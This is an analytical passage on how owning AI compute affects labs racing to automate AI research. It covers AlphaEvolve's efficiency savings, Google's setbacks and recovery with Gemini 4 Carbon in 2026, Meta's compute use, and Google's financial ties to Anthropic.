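Google also sells access to AlphaEvolve through Google Cloud. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain was far bigger than Gemini's 1%, perhaps because Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from Gemini's code.

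### What a small saving is worth

Finding a better scheduling rule costs about the same whether a company has a thousand chips or a million, but the saving grows with the number of chips. The table values a 0.7% saving at $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent:

| Capacity | H100-equivalents | Compute saved | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's compute from Core Automation's confirmed funding | 5,700 | 40 | $0.7 million |
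| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | 8,300 | $146 million |
| Google's working capacity, end of 2025 | 3.4 million | 24,000 | $420 million |

If the search costs $1 million, Core Automation loses money on it in the first year, while Google recovers the cost in a day. Google's actual saving is harder to value, because its worldwide compute includes many ordinary servers and its own chips cost it less than $2 an hour.

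Size explains most of this advantage, and a laboratory that rents a million chips also gains from a faster kernel. But Google can also redesign its chips and change how it schedules work across its data centres, which a laboratory that rents its compute can't do. Google can also keep what it saves on the machines it rents out.

A 0.7% saving adds only 0.7% to a laboratory's compute, whatever its size, so the relative gap between a large laboratory and a small one stays the same if both make the saving. Google gains a relative advantage only if it finds more of these savings than other laboratories do, and it has the resources to look for them even when each is tiny.

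### Google's year

Google started from a strong position. SemiAnalysis thought Gemini 3 Pro might have been the best model in the world when it came out in November 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to its release by declaring an internal "code red".

The next few months went badly for Google, according to SemiAnalysis' account in 腾讯科技's *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (2026). Gemini 3.5 Flash flopped, and Google quietly cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was rumoured to be no better than a Claude model from the previous year. In August Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up running it day to day. Jeff Dean, who had started the TPU programme, left to found a new laboratory and took several senior researchers with him. SemiAnalysis put Google's chance of regaining the lead at essentially zero and expected both Meta and SpaceX to pass it by the end of the year.

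Less than three months later, on 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon put Google back in first place on a combined index of nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The model came first in four of the nine, mostly in reasoning, knowledge and science.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was second in coding, scoring 59 on an index of coding agents against 62 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so Google was narrowly behind in the area most relevant to a research loop, even though it led overall. The overall lead may also have been short. When Carbon went on general sale on 10 November, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) already described its scores as "then-industry leading".

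### Meta, the other owner

Meta is a second test case. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of Meta's working compute went to its AI laboratory at the end of 2025. Meta probably used most of the rest to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, which earn it far more money than its AI models do. Mark Zuckerberg had promised the laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher", and Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI to help run the laboratory.

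*Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta was using so much of Google's Gemini that Google had to limit its access. Meta told its staff to use AI more sparingly. Meta had more than two million H100-equivalents of its own, so presumably its own models weren't good enough for some of the work, or its chips were busy.

By October Meta had improved. Its Muse Wonder model scored 1,659 points on a test of office work, ahead of Carbon's 1,609. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both with 1,678, even though American restrictions make it harder for Moonshot to get chips. One test of office work is weak evidence of research ability, but the result counts somewhat against the idea that the companies with the most chips will have the best models.

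### Why the chips weren't enough

Google had enough compute to give DeepMind a much larger research budget than OpenAI's. It used most of that compute for other things, which is why it didn't pull far ahead. The simple prediction that compute owners will pull ahead assumes they will put their chips into research, but a company with a profitable search engine and cloud business has good reasons not to.

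Google's allocation of compute explains less convincingly why DeepMind fell behind Anthropic, which probably had less compute than DeepMind. SemiAnalysis complains that Google divided its chips very inefficiently, with the Gemini and Cloud teams competing for them. DeepMind may therefore have used its chips badly, which would be a failure of organization more than a shortage.

SemiAnalysis also blames departures, especially among DeepMind's specialists in reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind today's coding agents. This fits the evidence well, because Google was weakest at coding. SemiAnalysis went too far in arguing that Dean and the others would never have left if they had believed in Gemini 4. Gemini 4 turned out well, and they may have left for other reasons.

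Carbon's success doesn't show that Google can manage without the people who left in August. Google was already training Gemini 4 in July, so much of the work was probably theirs. Any damage from their departure would appear in the 2027 models.

Google can still earn money from researchers who leave. David Silver, another well-known DeepMind researcher, founded a company in November 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, he raised billions of dollars from investors, including Google's venture fund, and spent the money renting chips from Google Cloud.

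The fourth explanation is that too little of the research was automated for owning the compute to matter much. AlphaEvolve's published effect on Gemini's training was 1%, while METR estimated that AI had raised Anthropic's overall pace of progress by roughly 60%. The two figures measure different things, and Google's other agents must have contributed something. But as long as people do most of the research, losing good researchers can outweigh the advantage of owning more chips.

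Talent and organization therefore seem to best explain Google's weak first half of the year, and allocation seems to best explain why it didn't build a large lead. Compute probably did help Google recover. Pichai said in July that the next generation of leading models would need much larger base models, and Google could still train one after a bad six months.

The prediction could still come true once agents do most of the work. In the earlier worked example, with a labour exponent of 0.55, Anthropic's model would have to do about 1.7 times as much research per chip for its 1.2 million H100-equivalents to match DeepMind's 1.6 million. If Google gave DeepMind all its running compute, Anthropic's model would have to do nearly seven times as much. Google would have to shut down most of its business to do that, but Anthropic could not easily offset even a partial shift with better models.

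### Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor

Google makes money from Anthropic even when Claude takes customers from Gemini. If a business spends $100 on Claude, Anthropic spends $58 of it on compute, at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic rented all of that compute from Google, and Google earned Cloud's overall operating margin of 36%, Google would keep $21. It would keep $36 if the business spent the $100 on Gemini at the same margin. Google would therefore lose less than half of its profit on that customer. The real loss is larger, because Anthropic also rents compute from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX.

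A stake in Anthropic at Google's agreed limit of 14.99% would have been worth about $225 billion at the listing price. Such holdings can noticeably affect Alphabet's results. In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shares in other companies, after gaining $10.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

Because of these interests, Google benefits if Claude wins, though it benefits more if Gemini does. This explains why Google would sell chips to Anthropic and back the financing of its data centres while still trying to beat it.

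The balance could change if automated research made one laboratory far more valuable than the rest, because Google would own all of a winning DeepMind but at most 15% of a winning Anthropic. Suppose the winner is worth $1.5 trillion. Each percentage point of the probability of winning that moves from Anthropic to DeepMind is then worth $15 billion to Google, minus up to $2.25 billion on its Anthropic shares. Anthropic has committed to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud until July 2033, which is about $18 billion a year if spread evenly. Google would therefore make money by taking the chips back for a year if that moved more than about 1.4 percentage points from Anthropic to DeepMind.

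That threshold is lower than the 2.5 points for SpaceX, and DeepMind is more likely to meet it. But Google would have to break a contract, and it might face lawsuits and regulators and lose its other tenants' trust. It would be easier for Google to keep the contract, which covers only the capacity it has already promised Anthropic, and give DeepMind first call on new chips, as it says it already does. Pichai says a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get any capacity for 2027. If DeepMind's agents can use every new chip, Anthropic will have to look elsewhere for the capacity to grow.
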